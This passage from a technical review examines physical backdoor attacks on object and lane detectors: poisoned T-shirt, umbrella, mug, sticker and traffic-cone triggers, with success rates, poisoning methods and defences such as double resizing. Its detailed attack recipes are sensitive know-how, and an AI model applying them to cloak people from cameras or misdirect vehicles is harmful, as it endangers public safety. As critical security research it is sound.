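| YOLOv3 | 416 × 416 | The same 20 | 86% |
| YOLOv4 | 512 × 512 | 20 | 95% |
| CenterNet | 512 × 512 | The same 20 | 36% |
| CenterNet | 512 × 512 | 28 | 84% |
| YOLOv4 | 512 × 512 | The same 28 | 99% |

With 70 randomly chosen images, both YOLOv4 and CenterNet missed the wearer 98% of the time, and clean accuracy barely changed. *TransCAB* presents these results as evidence that poisoned images made for one detector transfer to another. But the formula depends only on how the training software resizes images, not on the detector. The low figure for CenterNet more likely means that it needs more examples than YOLOv4 to learn the backdoor.

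With only 20 poisoned images, the choice of images matters a great deal. Among ten random sets of 20, one gave 59% on YOLOv4 and another 94%. The researchers noticed that the weaker set had more people with their backs to the camera, which hides the bear, and covered the six filming locations less evenly. They then tested three sets that avoided both problems, which averaged 90%, 94% and 91%. The 94% result matches that of the better random set to two decimal places, so it may well come from the same set, in which case only two of the three tests were new.

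The results also varied widely between videos. In each of those three tests, the detector missed the wearer in every frame of at least two videos, but in the video where the attack was least effective, it missed the wearer only 52 to 65% of the time. That video was not the same in all three tests. The poisoned images came from six scenes, and the test videos cover six types of scene, so the detector may have seen some of the places and people in training.

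Misclassifying the wearer as a dining table was harder, except on Faster R-CNN, where 20 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 93%. YOLOv4 needed more images to reach 80%, and CenterNet stayed below 80% even with 70 images. The researchers attribute this to how detectors choose training examples. YOLO and CenterNet learn from far more background than objects, so their training includes many examples of a person without a box but few of a person with a wrong box. Faster R-CNN uses a more even mixture. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' difficulty hiding people from Faster R-CNN by deleting boxes.

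### What the attacker has to know

Neither attack requires control of the victim's training, so a contractor could attempt either. But both require information that a contractor may not have. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the training data and knows the network's architecture, and so can build a similar network.

*Narcissus* (2022) describes an earlier clean-label attack that needs only typical examples of the target class and poisons 0.05% of the training set. The paper also reports that the attack works with a physical trigger, but Dao and colleagues object that it describes that test in too little detail to support a firm conclusion. The trigger is a conspicuous optimised pattern, so, as with *BadCLIP++*, part of any physical success might not come from the backdoor.

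The *TransCAB* attacker doesn't need to know which detector the victim will use, but must know its input size and the resizing method. The researchers consider this reasonable because most people keep the default settings. YOLOv4, for example, has three common input sizes, and an attacker can prepare 20 images for each, or 60 in total. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) had already used the same resizing trick against software that finds lane markings.

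This dependence gives the victim some simple defences. The victim can train at an unusual input size, or use a resizing method that averages all the pixels, so that the attacker can't control the result through a small group of them. The easiest defence, according to *TransCAB*, is to resize every training image twice, first to a random width and height and then to the detector's input size. The random step mixes the planted pixels with their neighbours or skips them, which breaks up the hidden picture. If the intermediate size is a whole multiple of the final one, the attack might occasionally survive.

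They say their experiments confirmed the effect of double resizing, but they give no figures and don't test an attacker who expects it. Such an attacker could try to hide a picture that survives many intermediate sizes, much as training on transformed triggers defeated ShrinkPad. This is probably harder, though, because the attacker has to control the result of an unknown resize, not just make a trigger that tolerates one.

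Double resizing also has to happen before training, so unlike ShrinkPad, it can't help someone who has bought a finished detector. By then the backdoor is in the weights and the attacker only needs the shirt. A company that trains its own detector could also have its checkers look at the images after resizing instead of before. *TransCAB* assumes that they look only at the full-size images, but the resized ones would clearly show the person in the bear shirt without a bounding box.

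## Staged video tests on object detectors

Most backdoor attacks on object detectors pursue goals that Chan and colleagues set out in *BadDet*, where the trigger was a chessboard pattern pasted into image files. An attacker can make the detector report an object that isn't there, assign the wrong class to the object with the trigger, or miss an object entirely (cloaking). The fourth goal is global misclassification, in which one trigger changes the class of every object in the picture.

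Other researchers soon extended the cloaking attack. Dunnett and colleagues describe a version by Luo and colleagues that can hide objects of any class, because the attacker shrinks the boxes of objects with the trigger to zero height and width. In a version by Cheng and colleagues, the attacker edits the images but not the boxes, so that the detector learns to associate the trigger with background.

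To test a trigger printed on a T-shirt, researchers film volunteers in a staged scene and run the detector on the frames. The footage includes the wearer turning round, sitting down and walking behind other people, whereas a chessboard trigger pasted into an image is always flat and in full view.

### A $3.50 T-shirt

In *Dangerous Cloak* (2022), Ma, Li and colleagues tried to hide people from a detector using a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it, which they bought online for about $3.50. Ma and colleagues published an extended version in 2025 with the same videos, and *TransCAB* used the same kind of shirt.

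The 502 poisoned images are frames from videos of three volunteers, filmed indoors and outdoors. Everyone in the images has a box drawn around them except the person in the blue shirt. Some of the people with boxes wore the same shirt in black or yellow, so that the detector would learn not to treat those colours as triggers.

The researchers later added 50 images taken in poor light or at long range. They combined the resulting 552 images with 14,041 ordinary ones from PASCAL VOC, for a poisoning rate of 3.8%. The rate reported in the papers, about 3%, counts only the original 502 images.

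For the main test, the researchers filmed 17 videos of volunteers on an iPhone 11 at 60 frames a second. They filmed two more in a crowded underground canteen, where the bystanders didn't know about the experiment. Nobody who wore the blue shirt in the test videos appeared in the training images, so the detector couldn't have memorised the wearers, which Wenger and colleagues' face classifiers might have done.

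The table shows how often each detector missed the wearer, averaged over the videos of each scene:

| Scene | Videos | Distance | People | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 3 | 1–2 m | 2–3 | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| Corridor, partly backlit | 1 | Up to 5 m | 2 | 98% | 100% | 91% |
| Camera moving round the wearer | 1 | Up to 1 m | 2 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Open ground in sunlight | 5 | Up to 7 m | 2–6 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
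| Car park entrance, dark to light | 3 | Up to 8 m | 2–3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court | 3 | 1–10 m | Over 10 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Canteen, poor light | 2 | Under 4 m | Crowd | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The backdoor hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test images. The backdoored YOLOv3 had a mean average precision of 86.1, compared with 86.2 for a clean one, and the other two detectors scored slightly higher with the backdoor.

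Ma and colleagues also list published results for adversarial patches, which hid people from YOLOv2 in 17 to 64% of cases. They call this a general, qualitative comparison because those results come from a different detector and different videos.

They conclude that distance and light matter most, because both affect how clearly the camera records the logo. The table only partly supports this. The attack on YOLOv3 was least successful at 1 to 2 m, in two videos where the wearer turns round, yet the detector never found the wearer on the basketball court, where people were up to 10 m away.

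Light and distance mattered more before the 50 extra images were added. With those images, YOLOv3's average over the main videos rose from 86% to 98%. Its result rose from 58% to 100% in one basketball video and from 70% to 100% in one car park video.

These gains show that a few well-chosen images can fix a weakness, but they also make the final figures harder to interpret. The extra images covered the same kinds of difficult conditions as the test videos, and Ma and colleagues describe adding them as "tuning" the poisoned data. If they chose the conditions after seeing which videos failed, the 86% is a better guide than the final figures to how the shirt would perform somewhere new.

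### Which frames count

Both papers define the attack success rate as the share of "tested frames" in which no box matches the wearer. Neither paper specifies whether these are all the frames in each video, which matters because the shirt stops working when the bear is out of sight.

In one video, three people walk down into the car park with their backs to the camera, so the bear on the wearer's shirt is hidden and only blue cloth is visible. The detector missed the wearer in only 5 of 661 frames. Ma and colleagues count this as correct behaviour, since the trigger is the combination of blue cloth and bear, and they leave the video out of the averages.

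In another video, the wearer turns a full circle about 1 to 2 m from the camera. If he turned steadily throughout, his chest would face away from the camera half the time. If the attack worked only when the bear was visible, the detector would find him in those frames, and attack success could not be much above 50%. The published rates are 83% for YOLOv3, 97% for YOLOv4 and 100% for CenterNet.

The video with the moving camera raises the same question. The camera starts behind the wearer and swings about 210° to the front, yet all three detectors missed him in at least 99.8% of tested frames. The papers also state that the detectors identified him in these two videos whenever the bear was absent. The attack's success rate against CenterNet was 100% in both videos, so the statement can't be true of CenterNet if the tested frames included any without the bear.

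The researchers probably left out frames in which the bear was hidden. The published percentages allow a rough check, because each must be a whole number of frames divided by the same total. For the full-turn video, the results from YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN all fit a total of 321 frames and no other total below 400. Six seconds of video at 60 frames a second would contain about 360. For a similar video in which the wearer turns 150° and back, the same method gives 466 frames out of roughly 480.

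If Ma and colleagues dropped the frames without the bear, there were few to drop, perhaps because the wearer turned quickly. Otherwise, the detectors also missed him from behind at close range, which would contradict the papers' description and the car park video. The rates for these videos therefore don't show that the shirt works from every angle. Ma and colleagues have released the 552 training images and all 19 videos, so another team could settle the question by labelling the frames in which the bear is visible.

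The papers also give no miss rates for clean detectors on the same videos. Someone sitting a metre from a phone may be partly out of frame, which could make any detector draw a poorly fitting box. A failed attack on Faster R-CNN, described below, gives a rough baseline. That detector missed the wearer in 1% of frames in the 150° video and 11% in the full-turn video, so the scenes probably aren't very hard.

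### Other colours and other bears

Ma and colleagues tested whether similar shirts also hide people by dressing five students in the bear shirt, each in a different colour, and having them take turns wearing the blue one. In the published frames, CenterNet missed whoever wore blue and detected the other four, though two of those colours had never appeared in training.

The next videos showed people in three blue shirts with different pictures on them. The detector missed the wearer in 0.4%, 14.5% and 0% of frames, respectively. A stranger who happened to wear the second shirt would go undetected in about one frame in seven.

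Ma and colleagues attribute this to the training images, which included bear shirts in other colours, each with a correct box, but no blue shirts with other pictures. Training on these images would push the detector to distinguish colours more than pictures. Wenger and colleagues found the same pattern with sunglasses, which became a much more selective trigger when the training data included people in ordinary eyeglasses. Adding blue shirts with other pictures would probably help too, although Ma and colleagues didn't try it.

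YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 received images 416 pixels wide. With a 70° field of view, a bear 20 cm across would span about 30 pixels at 2 m but only 6 at 10 m, according to the pixel formula from the computer tests. Six pixels are too few to show a bear, so at long range the detector may have responded to any pale shape on blue cloth. A fair test would therefore include lookalikes at long range.

In a preliminary test, a hat also worked as a trigger. Ma and colleagues chose the T-shirt for the full study because a guard might ask someone to take off a hat, but rarely a T-shirt.

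### Why Faster R-CNN resisted

With the same poisoned images, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in only 14% of frames on average. Two videos of a car park entrance had rates of 89% and 81%, while the other 14 videos averaged about 4%. A third video of the same entrance had a rate of 5%, and the papers don't explain the difference.

Ma and colleagues attribute the resistance to how the region-proposal stage trains. It starts with many candidate boxes spread over the image. A candidate counts as an object if it is the best match for a labelled box or overlaps one with an IoU above 0.7, and as background if its IoU is below 0.3. Training then uses about 256 candidates from each image, picking the background ones at random.

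The few candidates that cover the wearer, who has no box, compete with those covering walls, floor and sky, so training rarely picks them.

An attacker who runs the training can fix this by using the wearer as an example of background far more often. Ma and colleagues drew a correct box around the wearer after all, but counted candidates that closely overlapped it as background, when these would normally count as objects.

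They also added a loss that makes the wearer look like an empty patch to the network:

$$L_f = \frac{1}{|D_p|} \sum_{x \in D_p} \text{SmoothL1}\big(F(x),\, F(x_{\text{mask}})\big)$$

$D_p$ is the set of poisoned images, and $x_{\text{mask}}$ is a copy of image $x$ with a solid grey block over the person wearing the shirt. $F$ is the part of the network that extracts features, and SmoothL1 measures how far apart two sets of features are. The loss is low when the network extracts nearly the same features from the person as from the grey block. Training adds this loss to the detector's usual loss whenever a batch contains poisoned images.

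With both changes, the average success rate rose from 14% to 94%, and mean average precision was 79.8 with or without the backdoor. Ma and colleagues didn't test the changes separately, so either one alone might be enough.

Faster R-CNN may still be vulnerable to poisoned data bought from outside, even though the attack failed at a poisoning rate of about 3%. Chan and colleagues had some success hiding people from it through poisoned images alone, although they used a digital trigger and poisoned 20% of the images. The random choice of background makes each poisoned image less effective, but using more of them could make up for that.

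### Fine-tuning the detector for a new task

Ma and colleagues also tested the attack through a pretrained model, assuming that a user downloads the backdoored CenterNet and wants it to recognise elephants and stop signs as well as the original 20 classes. They fine-tuned it on the ordinary VOC images, 300 images for each original class from COCO, 89 of elephants and 69 of stop signs. They trained it for 50 passes through the data with most of the network frozen, then 50 more with all of it trainable.

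The average success rate fell from 99% to 79%. In the four videos where everybody stayed within about 2 m of the camera, the detector still missed the wearer in every tested frame. In the other 12 videos, the average was 71%, and in the longest one, filmed outdoors, the rate dropped from 97% to 53%.

Fine-tuning apparently weakened the response to small or unclear views of the shirt first. Someone running a car park camera might therefore get partial protection when the shirt is far away but none when it is close. Ma and colleagues expect longer fine-tuning to reduce the attack's success rate further, but they stopped at 100 passes.

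### A person under an umbrella

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of a logo being hidden from view by using the relative position of two objects as the trigger. One example is a person holding an umbrella overhead, which looks much the same from all sides. The umbrella's colour and pattern don't matter.

The attacker only changes labels and doesn't need to edit images, take photographs or control the training, so a contractor hired to draw bounding boxes could carry out the attack. The attacker first looks for a class of object that often overlaps people in the data set, scoring each class by the share of cases in which its boxes overlap people's boxes plus their average IoU.

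The next step is to define "under an umbrella" using the corners of the boxes. With p for the person and u for the umbrella, and with y measured downwards from the top of the image, the conditions are:

$$y_u^{\min} < y_p^{\min} < y_u^{\max}, \qquad x_u^{\min} < x_p^{\min} < x_u^{\max}, \qquad x_u^{\min} < x_p^{\max} < x_u^{\max}$$

The top of the person's bounding box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's box must fit within the umbrella's width. A program that checked the existing boxes in COCO's 118,287 training images found 3,645 such person-umbrella pairs in 1,779 images, a poisoning rate of 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues deleted the person's box to cloak the person, or changed its class to "stop sign" to cause misclassification.

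They trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on this data, then filmed nine videos with an iPhone 13. Six had a person steadily holding an umbrella at distances from 1 to 17 m, in various kinds of light and at angles up to a full turn. In the other three, the umbrella moved in and out of the trigger position at a distance of 5.5 m. The results, averaged over the videos, were:

| Test | YOLOv3, "stop sign" | YOLOv3, cloaking | YOLOv8, "stop sign" | YOLOv8, cloaking |
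|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady umbrella | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Moving umbrella, in trigger position | 98.0% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| Moving umbrella, out of trigger position | 1.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% |

For the moving umbrella, Zhao and colleagues scored frames with and without the trigger separately. The T-shirt videos should have been scored the same way. The last row shows the rate of false activation, which was highest, at 11%, when YOLOv8 processed a video with a different umbrella. Most errors occurred when the person was just inside or just outside the required position.

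The high rates are impressive because training used only ordinary COCO images, none from the filmed locations. They also stayed high with different people and umbrellas. In the video with a full turn, the success rate was above 95% for both detectors and both effects, as expected for a trigger with no front or back.

YOLOv3 makes predictions on grids of different fineness, and Zhao and colleagues found that two of these grids responded differently to the trigger, a clue to how the detector recognises it. On the 40-by-40 grid, the cell at the person under the umbrella gave a high score for "stop sign". The 80-by-80 grid showed no such effect, probably because each of its cells draws on too small an area to include both the person and the umbrella.

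The attack can affect both objects at once. YOLOv3 labelled the person "stop sign" and the umbrella "boat" in nearly 100% of trigger frames, and missed both in 95%.

But an attacker can only use a trigger that already appears often enough in the data set. In a test on one video, attack success levelled off only when the poisoning rate exceeded 0.9%. Because the trigger must be fairly common, strangers will set it off too. On a wet day, a detector with this backdoor would miss many of the people in a crowd.

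Despite this large fault, mean average precision fell by less than one point. If COCO's 5,000 validation images resemble its training images, only about 75 contain the trigger, which is too few to lower the average much. A customer who tested the detector on a few pictures of a rainy street would probably find the backdoor.

### What a short clip leaves out

Unlike photographs, staged video can show whether a trigger keeps working through several seconds of movement. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a large frame count is weaker evidence than it seems. The 11,400 frames in the main T-shirt test come from 17 scenes totaling 190 seconds.

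The volunteers also knew about the camera and moved as the researchers asked. In the canteen, the bystanders behaved naturally, but the person in the shirt stayed within 4 m of the phone and turned no more than 10° away from it. Security cameras often hang near the ceiling and point down, so they would capture more of the umbrella and less of the bear.

Distance matters most for cars. At 50 km/h, a car with half a second to react and firm braking needs roughly 21 m to stop. The T-shirt videos cover distances only up to 10 m, and the umbrella videos up to 17 m. If a detector finds a pedestrian at 25 m and loses her at 10 m, the car should already be braking by then. A test must start further away and include the software that decides when to brake to support the claim that such a backdoor would cause a collision.

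For a camera at a doorway, 10 m is more than enough. But neither study tested tracking software, which follows people from frame to frame and may keep following them through a short gap in detection.

### Attacks on the step that removes duplicates

Detector Collapse, a 2024 attack, is designed to disable the detector altogether. One form fills the output with false boxes, and another makes the detector miss the objects in the scene.

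The flood of candidate boxes can also slow the computer. Non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, may have to compare each candidate with every other. For n candidates, it makes up to n(n−1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 candidates and almost 50 million for 10,000. A detector in a car might then deliver its results too late to be useful.

According to Zhao and colleagues, Detector Collapse uses an image generator to produce examples of the trigger under many conditions. In the T-shirt study, YOLOv3 missed the wearer more often after training on the 50 extra images taken in poor light or at long range, which gives some support for varying the training images. An operator would soon notice a screen full of false boxes, so Detector Collapse is better suited to sabotage than to evading a camera.

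*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also exploits non-maximum suppression, but more subtly. As in *CIS-BA*, the trigger is an interaction between objects in the scene. According to a third-party summary by Papernotes, the attacker adds boxes to the training labels without changing any pixels, and also forces the detector to rank certain boxes above others. When two objects overlap in a real scene, non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the higher confidence, which is now the attacker's, and can delete the correct one.

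Suppose a person walks in front of a bicycle. A false "person" box off to one side, with a confidence of 0.9, could cause the detector to discard the correct box, with a confidence of 0.8, if the two overlap enough. The detector would then report the person in the wrong place. Detectors that remove duplicates separately for each class would be harder to make mislabel an object, because a false "bicycle" box couldn't delete a correct "person" box.

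Huo and colleagues report that the attack can make various detectors misclassify, misplace or miss objects, or detect ones that aren't there, on various data sets. They also claim that it works in physical environments, but their abstract gives no success rates, so this claim is weaker evidence than the umbrella videos. An attacker probably needs control of training to force the ranking of boxes, whereas the umbrella attack requires only changed labels.

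### A mug from many sides

*Phantom* should have no effect on DETR, because DETR doesn't use non-maximum suppression. In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues backdoor DETR using a mug as the trigger. Their earlier tests had shown that a patch DETR learned in one corner of the picture rarely worked elsewhere, so they set out to vary everything about the trigger during training.

The researchers photographed the trigger, a mug, while moving the camera around it. For each poisoned image, the attacker picks one of these views, resizes it at random and pastes it at a random position in a COCO picture. The attacker runs the training and poisons 30% of the images for misclassification or 70% for cloaking, far more than in the T-shirt or umbrella attack.

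Liu and colleagues compared this with the *BadNets* method, which uses one patch in one place. The table shows attack success with a trigger 50 pixels wide, first in the top left corner and then averaged over positions across the whole image:

| Effect | *BadNets*, corner | *BadNets*, all positions | *DETOUR*, corner | *DETOUR*, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object becomes "person" | 85% | 4% | 85% | 83% |
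| Phantom object | 100% | 27% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Cloaking | 97% | 16% | 98% | 91% |

Both methods work about equally well in the corner, so testing only there would have missed the difference between them. Varying the trigger's position in training makes it usable almost anywhere. Liu and colleagues also chose a random view of the mug for each test position, so the results suggest that the backdoor tolerates changes in viewpoint.

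However, all of these results come from edited images. A pasted mug has no hand around it, and its lighting doesn't match the room's. A real mug would also look that large only near the camera. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 70° field of view, a mug 10 cm across spans 50 pixels at a distance of about 90 cm and fewer than 5 at 10 m.

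## Tests on roads: traffic signs, vehicles and lane markings

In the best-known road test of a physical backdoor, Gu and colleagues (2017) stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and took a single photograph of it. Their backdoored detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They made sure no cars were in the area and removed the note afterwards.

The photograph shows that the attack can work on a real sign, but little else. Someone standing on the pavement can choose the distance and hold the camera still, while a passing car's camera records the sign from changing distances and angles.

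Gu and colleagues' digital tests were more thorough. They used Faster R-CNN and a US dataset of 8,612 images with three broad classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each roughly the size of a Post-it note. They pasted the trigger onto the lower part of the sign and scaled it to the sign's bounding box. They didn't adjust it for the sign's angle because the dataset didn't include that information.

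When a trigger was pasted on stop signs, the backdoored detectors labelled 90 to 94% of them as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three points of the clean detector's 90%. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, a drop that a customer checking only the average would miss.

In another version of the attack, the yellow square was meant to cause any wrong answer. The backdoored detector classified only 1% of the marked signs correctly. A detector without a backdoor classified 82% of them correctly, so few of the mistakes came from the square covering part of the sign.

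The backdoor also partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of the network to recognise Swedish signs. The yellow square lowered the retrained network's accuracy from 75% to 62%, but lowered the accuracy of a network that started clean only from 73% to 70%. An attacker can strengthen the effect by multiplying the weights leading into the neurons that respond to the trigger. Multiplying them by 20 reduced accuracy on marked signs to 45%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs to 68%.

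### Filming from a car and a drone

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, tested several detector architectures on video from moving cars and drones. They released the videos as the DriveByFlyBy dataset, which academics can use free of charge. Doan and colleagues give its size as 44 videos and over 32,000 frames, in two parts:

| | Traffic signs | Vehicles |
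|---|---|---|
| Camera | Phone on a car's dashboard | GoPro on a drone |
| Resolution | 3840 × 2160 | 1920 × 1440 |
| Speed | 30–80 km/h | About 20 km/h |
| Distance | 10–60 m | About 20 m above the cars |
| Triggers | Blue Post-it note, flower sticker | "Target" sticker, "RGB" sticker |
| Position | Note at the top, at the bottom, at both or outside the sign; flower at the bottom | On top of the car |

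The videos were filmed at different times of day, in direct sun and in the shade of trees and other objects. Some show no trigger, so a tester can also check how the detector behaves on ordinary signs and cars.

Doan and colleagues show the detector labelling a give-way sign and an 80 km/h sign as 110 km/h, and cars as motorcycles. Their web page *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset* also shows a cloaking version that hides stop, give-way, keep-left, T-junction, right-turn and 80 km/h signs from the detector.

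A car approaching a sign at 80 km/h covers the 50 m between the longest and shortest distances in 2.3 seconds, or about 68 frames at 30 frames a second. At 30 km/h, it takes 6 seconds.

The trigger is also tiny in the image for most of that time. With the 70° field of view assumed earlier, a standard 7.6 cm note spans about 21 pixels at 10 m and between 3 and 4 at 60 m. If the detector shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide, the note spans 3 or 4 pixels at 10 m and about half a pixel at 60 m.

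Motion blur has the opposite pattern. A sign beside the road moves across the picture faster as the car gets closer:

$$\text{blur in pixels} \approx f \, \frac{x v}{d^2} \, t$$

Here f is the focal length in pixels (about 2,742 for this camera), x is the sign's sideways distance from the camera, d is its distance ahead, v is the car's speed and t is the exposure time. For a sign 4 m to the side, a speed of 80 km/h and an exposure of 1/200 of a second, the blur is about 12 pixels at 10 m but only a third of a pixel at 60 m. With an exposure of 1/1000, which is more likely in full sun, the blur is about 2 pixels at 10 m. In poor light, the note may therefore be too small to recognise from far away and too blurred close up.

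The drone videos may be easier in this respect. The drone flies at a roughly constant height, so a sticker on a car's roof changes size much less than a note on a sign does as a car approaches it.

### Why a pasted trigger might fail on the road

Attackers usually insert triggers digitally, by pasting them onto training images. Doan and colleagues' main finding is that this method doesn't produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, although it works on classifiers. In Wenger and colleagues' face experiments, for example, real sunglasses and bandanas worked about as well as pasted ones.

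Doan and colleagues point to how detectors work and the difficult conditions they work in. The trigger's size is probably also a large part of the explanation. A face classifier receives a photograph in which the face fills much of the frame, so sunglasses may cover a third of its width, while the note on the sign covers a few pixels.

A digitally pasted note also has sharp edges and even colour in every training image. From a moving car 40 m away, a real note looks like a bluish blur whose shade depends on the sun. If the training images contain no such blurs, the detector isn't trained to connect them with the attacker's label. Pasted and real objects differ less on a face, because the camera is close and the light is usually good.

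The other likely reason is that a classifier outputs one label per image, while a detector produces many overlapping candidate boxes for the same sign. A weak trigger changes a classifier's label if it raises the score for the attacker's class even slightly above the score for the correct class. A detector may still keep a box with the correct class, because the trigger affects only some of the candidates.

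### How MORPHING builds its images

Doan and colleagues designed a method called MORPHING to avoid this problem. According to Dunnett and colleagues, who re-implemented it, the attacker first collects images of physical triggers. The method then divides each training image into a grid, finds the empty cells and adds objects with the trigger to some of them. To cause misclassification, it gives an added sign a bounding box with the attacker's label, such as "110 km/h".

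The attacker therefore doesn't need to alter the signs already in the picture, which keep their correct labels. The same image can contain an ordinary give-way sign labelled "give way" and another that has a note on it and is labelled "110 km/h". This should help the detector learn that the note changes the label.

The poisoning rate is the chance of adding an object to each empty cell, which can make it look lower than it is. Suppose an image has 12 empty cells and the rate is 10%. The chance that the image gets at least one added object is:

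$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{12} \approx 0.72$$

The attacker would thus alter about 72% of such images, although the stated rate is 10%.

Dunnett and colleagues point out two practical drawbacks of MORPHING. The attacker has to build a separate collection of objects to insert, and the scenes must have enough empty space, so a road with one or two signs suits the method better than a crowded shopping street. A checker might also notice a give-way sign floating in the sky.

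Doan and colleagues report that MORPHING is "remarkably successful" with physical triggers. They also made versions whose poisoned images have correct labels or an invisible trigger, and found that real objects still activated the backdoor. The existing defences they tested had little success against it.

### A retest with different results

Dunnett and colleagues (2026) used the same sign footage to compare MORPHING with other attacks, and their results don't fit the original finding well. They trained four detectors on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset. For the standard pasted attack, *BadDet*, they added a blue square to the signs. Its width was a tenth of the sign's shorter side, with a minimum of 4 pixels and a maximum of 24. They also tested their own attack, *BadDet+*, which requires the attacker to control training.

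The table shows how often each detector gave a real sign with a blue note the attacker's class. The figure in brackets is how often it still reported the true class, possibly in a second box. All figures are averages over notes at the top, at the bottom and in both places:

| Detector | Pasted trigger (*BadDet*) | MORPHING | *BadDet+* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 80% (81%) | 77% (83%) | 85% (44%) |
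| Faster R-CNN | 94% (99%) | 76% (84%) | 90% (27%) |
| DINO | 80% (22%) | 42% (34%) | 82% (19%) |
| YOLOv5 | 82% (22%) | 74% (30%) | 68% (31%) |

The pasted trigger beat MORPHING on every detector by the usual measure of attack success. That measure is partly misleading for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, which nearly always detected the true class as well. But on DINO and YOLOv5 the pasted trigger usually removed the true class too, so an attacker with only an image editor would have done well against either.

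One pattern does support Doan and colleagues. When Dunnett and colleagues moved from edited test images to the real footage, the pasted attack lost 2 to 14 percentage points, while MORPHING gained 5 to 20. This would make sense if the detector learns more about how a real note looks from MORPHING, which trains on images of real triggers.

The cloaking results are also closer to the original finding:

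| Detector | Pasted trigger, edited images | Pasted trigger, real signs | MORPHING, real signs | *BadDet+*, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59% | 15% | 15% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 0.5% | 8% | 62% |
| DINO | 94% | 70% | 55% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 36% | 51% | 66% |

The success rate of cloaking on FCOS fell from 59% with pasted triggers to 15% with real ones, and that 15% may be little more than the share of signs the detector would miss anyway. The success rate also fell by nearly half on YOLOv5. Faster R-CNN barely learned the attack, as in Ma and colleagues' T-shirt tests. DINO was the only detector on which a pasted trigger hid most of the real signs. MORPHING worked better than pasting on two detectors, but not by enough to make it a reliable way of hiding signs.

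### What could explain the disagreement

The two groups may have tested the detectors on different tasks. In Doan and colleagues' demonstrations, the detector reports one specific sign as another. Dunnett and colleagues used the broad categories in the Mapillary labels, and moving a sign into another broad category may be easier than making the detector report a specific sign such as "110 km/h".

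They also tested only the blue note on traffic signs, so the retest does not show whether pasting would work for the flower, which has more detail that could be lost at a distance, or for stickers on car roofs.

MORPHING may have been at a disadvantage. Dunnett and colleagues adapted its cloaking version to hide any object class, and they used each method's default poisoning rate, although the rates measure different things. When they trained with triggers in random positions, MORPHING's misclassification rate on DINO dropped from 42% to 14%, while the pasted attack lost at most about six points on any detector. Each group was also promoting its own attack and found it better overall than the older ones.

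A fairer test would train the same detector twice with the same number of triggered objects, once with pasted triggers and once with photographed ones. It would then run both versions on the same frames and break down the results by distance. If pasted triggers fail mainly beyond 30 m, both groups could be right, but at different distances.

Digital insertion can work against detectors when the trigger is plain, the attacker scales it to the object, and a wrong label counts as success even if the right label is still there, so for now it seems too strong to conclude that the method fails for detectors. It works much less well for cloaking, where every confident box on the object has to disappear. This difference helps explain the stop sign photograph, since Gu and colleagues used a plain yellow square, scaled it to each sign in training, and wanted only to replace one of three broad labels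 with another.

Dunnett and colleagues raised the *BadDet* poisoning rate as far as 100%, but FCOS and Faster R-CNN still reported the true class on some triggered signs. Extra poisoning did suppress the duplicate labels with DINO and YOLOv5. For a company that buys its training data, the choice of detector may therefore affect the risk as much as the number of poisoned images does.

### Two traffic cones beside a lane

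Cars also use cameras to find lane markings. A lane detector outputs each lane boundary as a series of points rather than a class, so an attacker has to teach it to put the points in the wrong place.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used traffic cones as a backdoor trigger in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. The trigger is two cones close together, one standing and one lying on its side, in the adjacent lane near the boundary. Cones look normal on a road, but the researchers found no examples of this arrangement in common traffic data sets, so roadworks should rarely set off the backdoor.

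The attacker pastes traffic cones into some training images and redraws the labeled lane boundary to lead in another direction. Han and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies or labels the data and doesn't know which detector the victim will train.

They measured the attack by the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one:

$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\overrightarrow{P_s P_g} \cdot \overrightarrow{P_s P_t}}{\lVert \overrightarrow{P_s P_g} \rVert \, \lVert \overrightarrow{P_s P_t} \rVert}$$

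$P_s$ is the car's position, $P_g$ is the midpoint between the far ends of the true lane boundaries, and $P_t$ is the corresponding midpoint for the predicted boundaries. The angle is zero when the prediction is perfect.

For the digital tests, they used TuSimple, a collection with 3,626 training images of roads, and poisoned between 20 and 100 of them, or 0.6 to 2.8%. They tested four detectors that find lanes in different ways, each on 50 images with the cones. The average angles were:

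| Detector | How it finds a lane | No backdoor | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Decides whether each pixel is on a boundary | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | Adjusts a set of preset lines | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | Picks a position in each row of the image | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | Fits a curve with a polynomial | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

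Twenty images were enough for most of the effect. On images without the cones, the backdoored detectors were about as accurate as clean ones.

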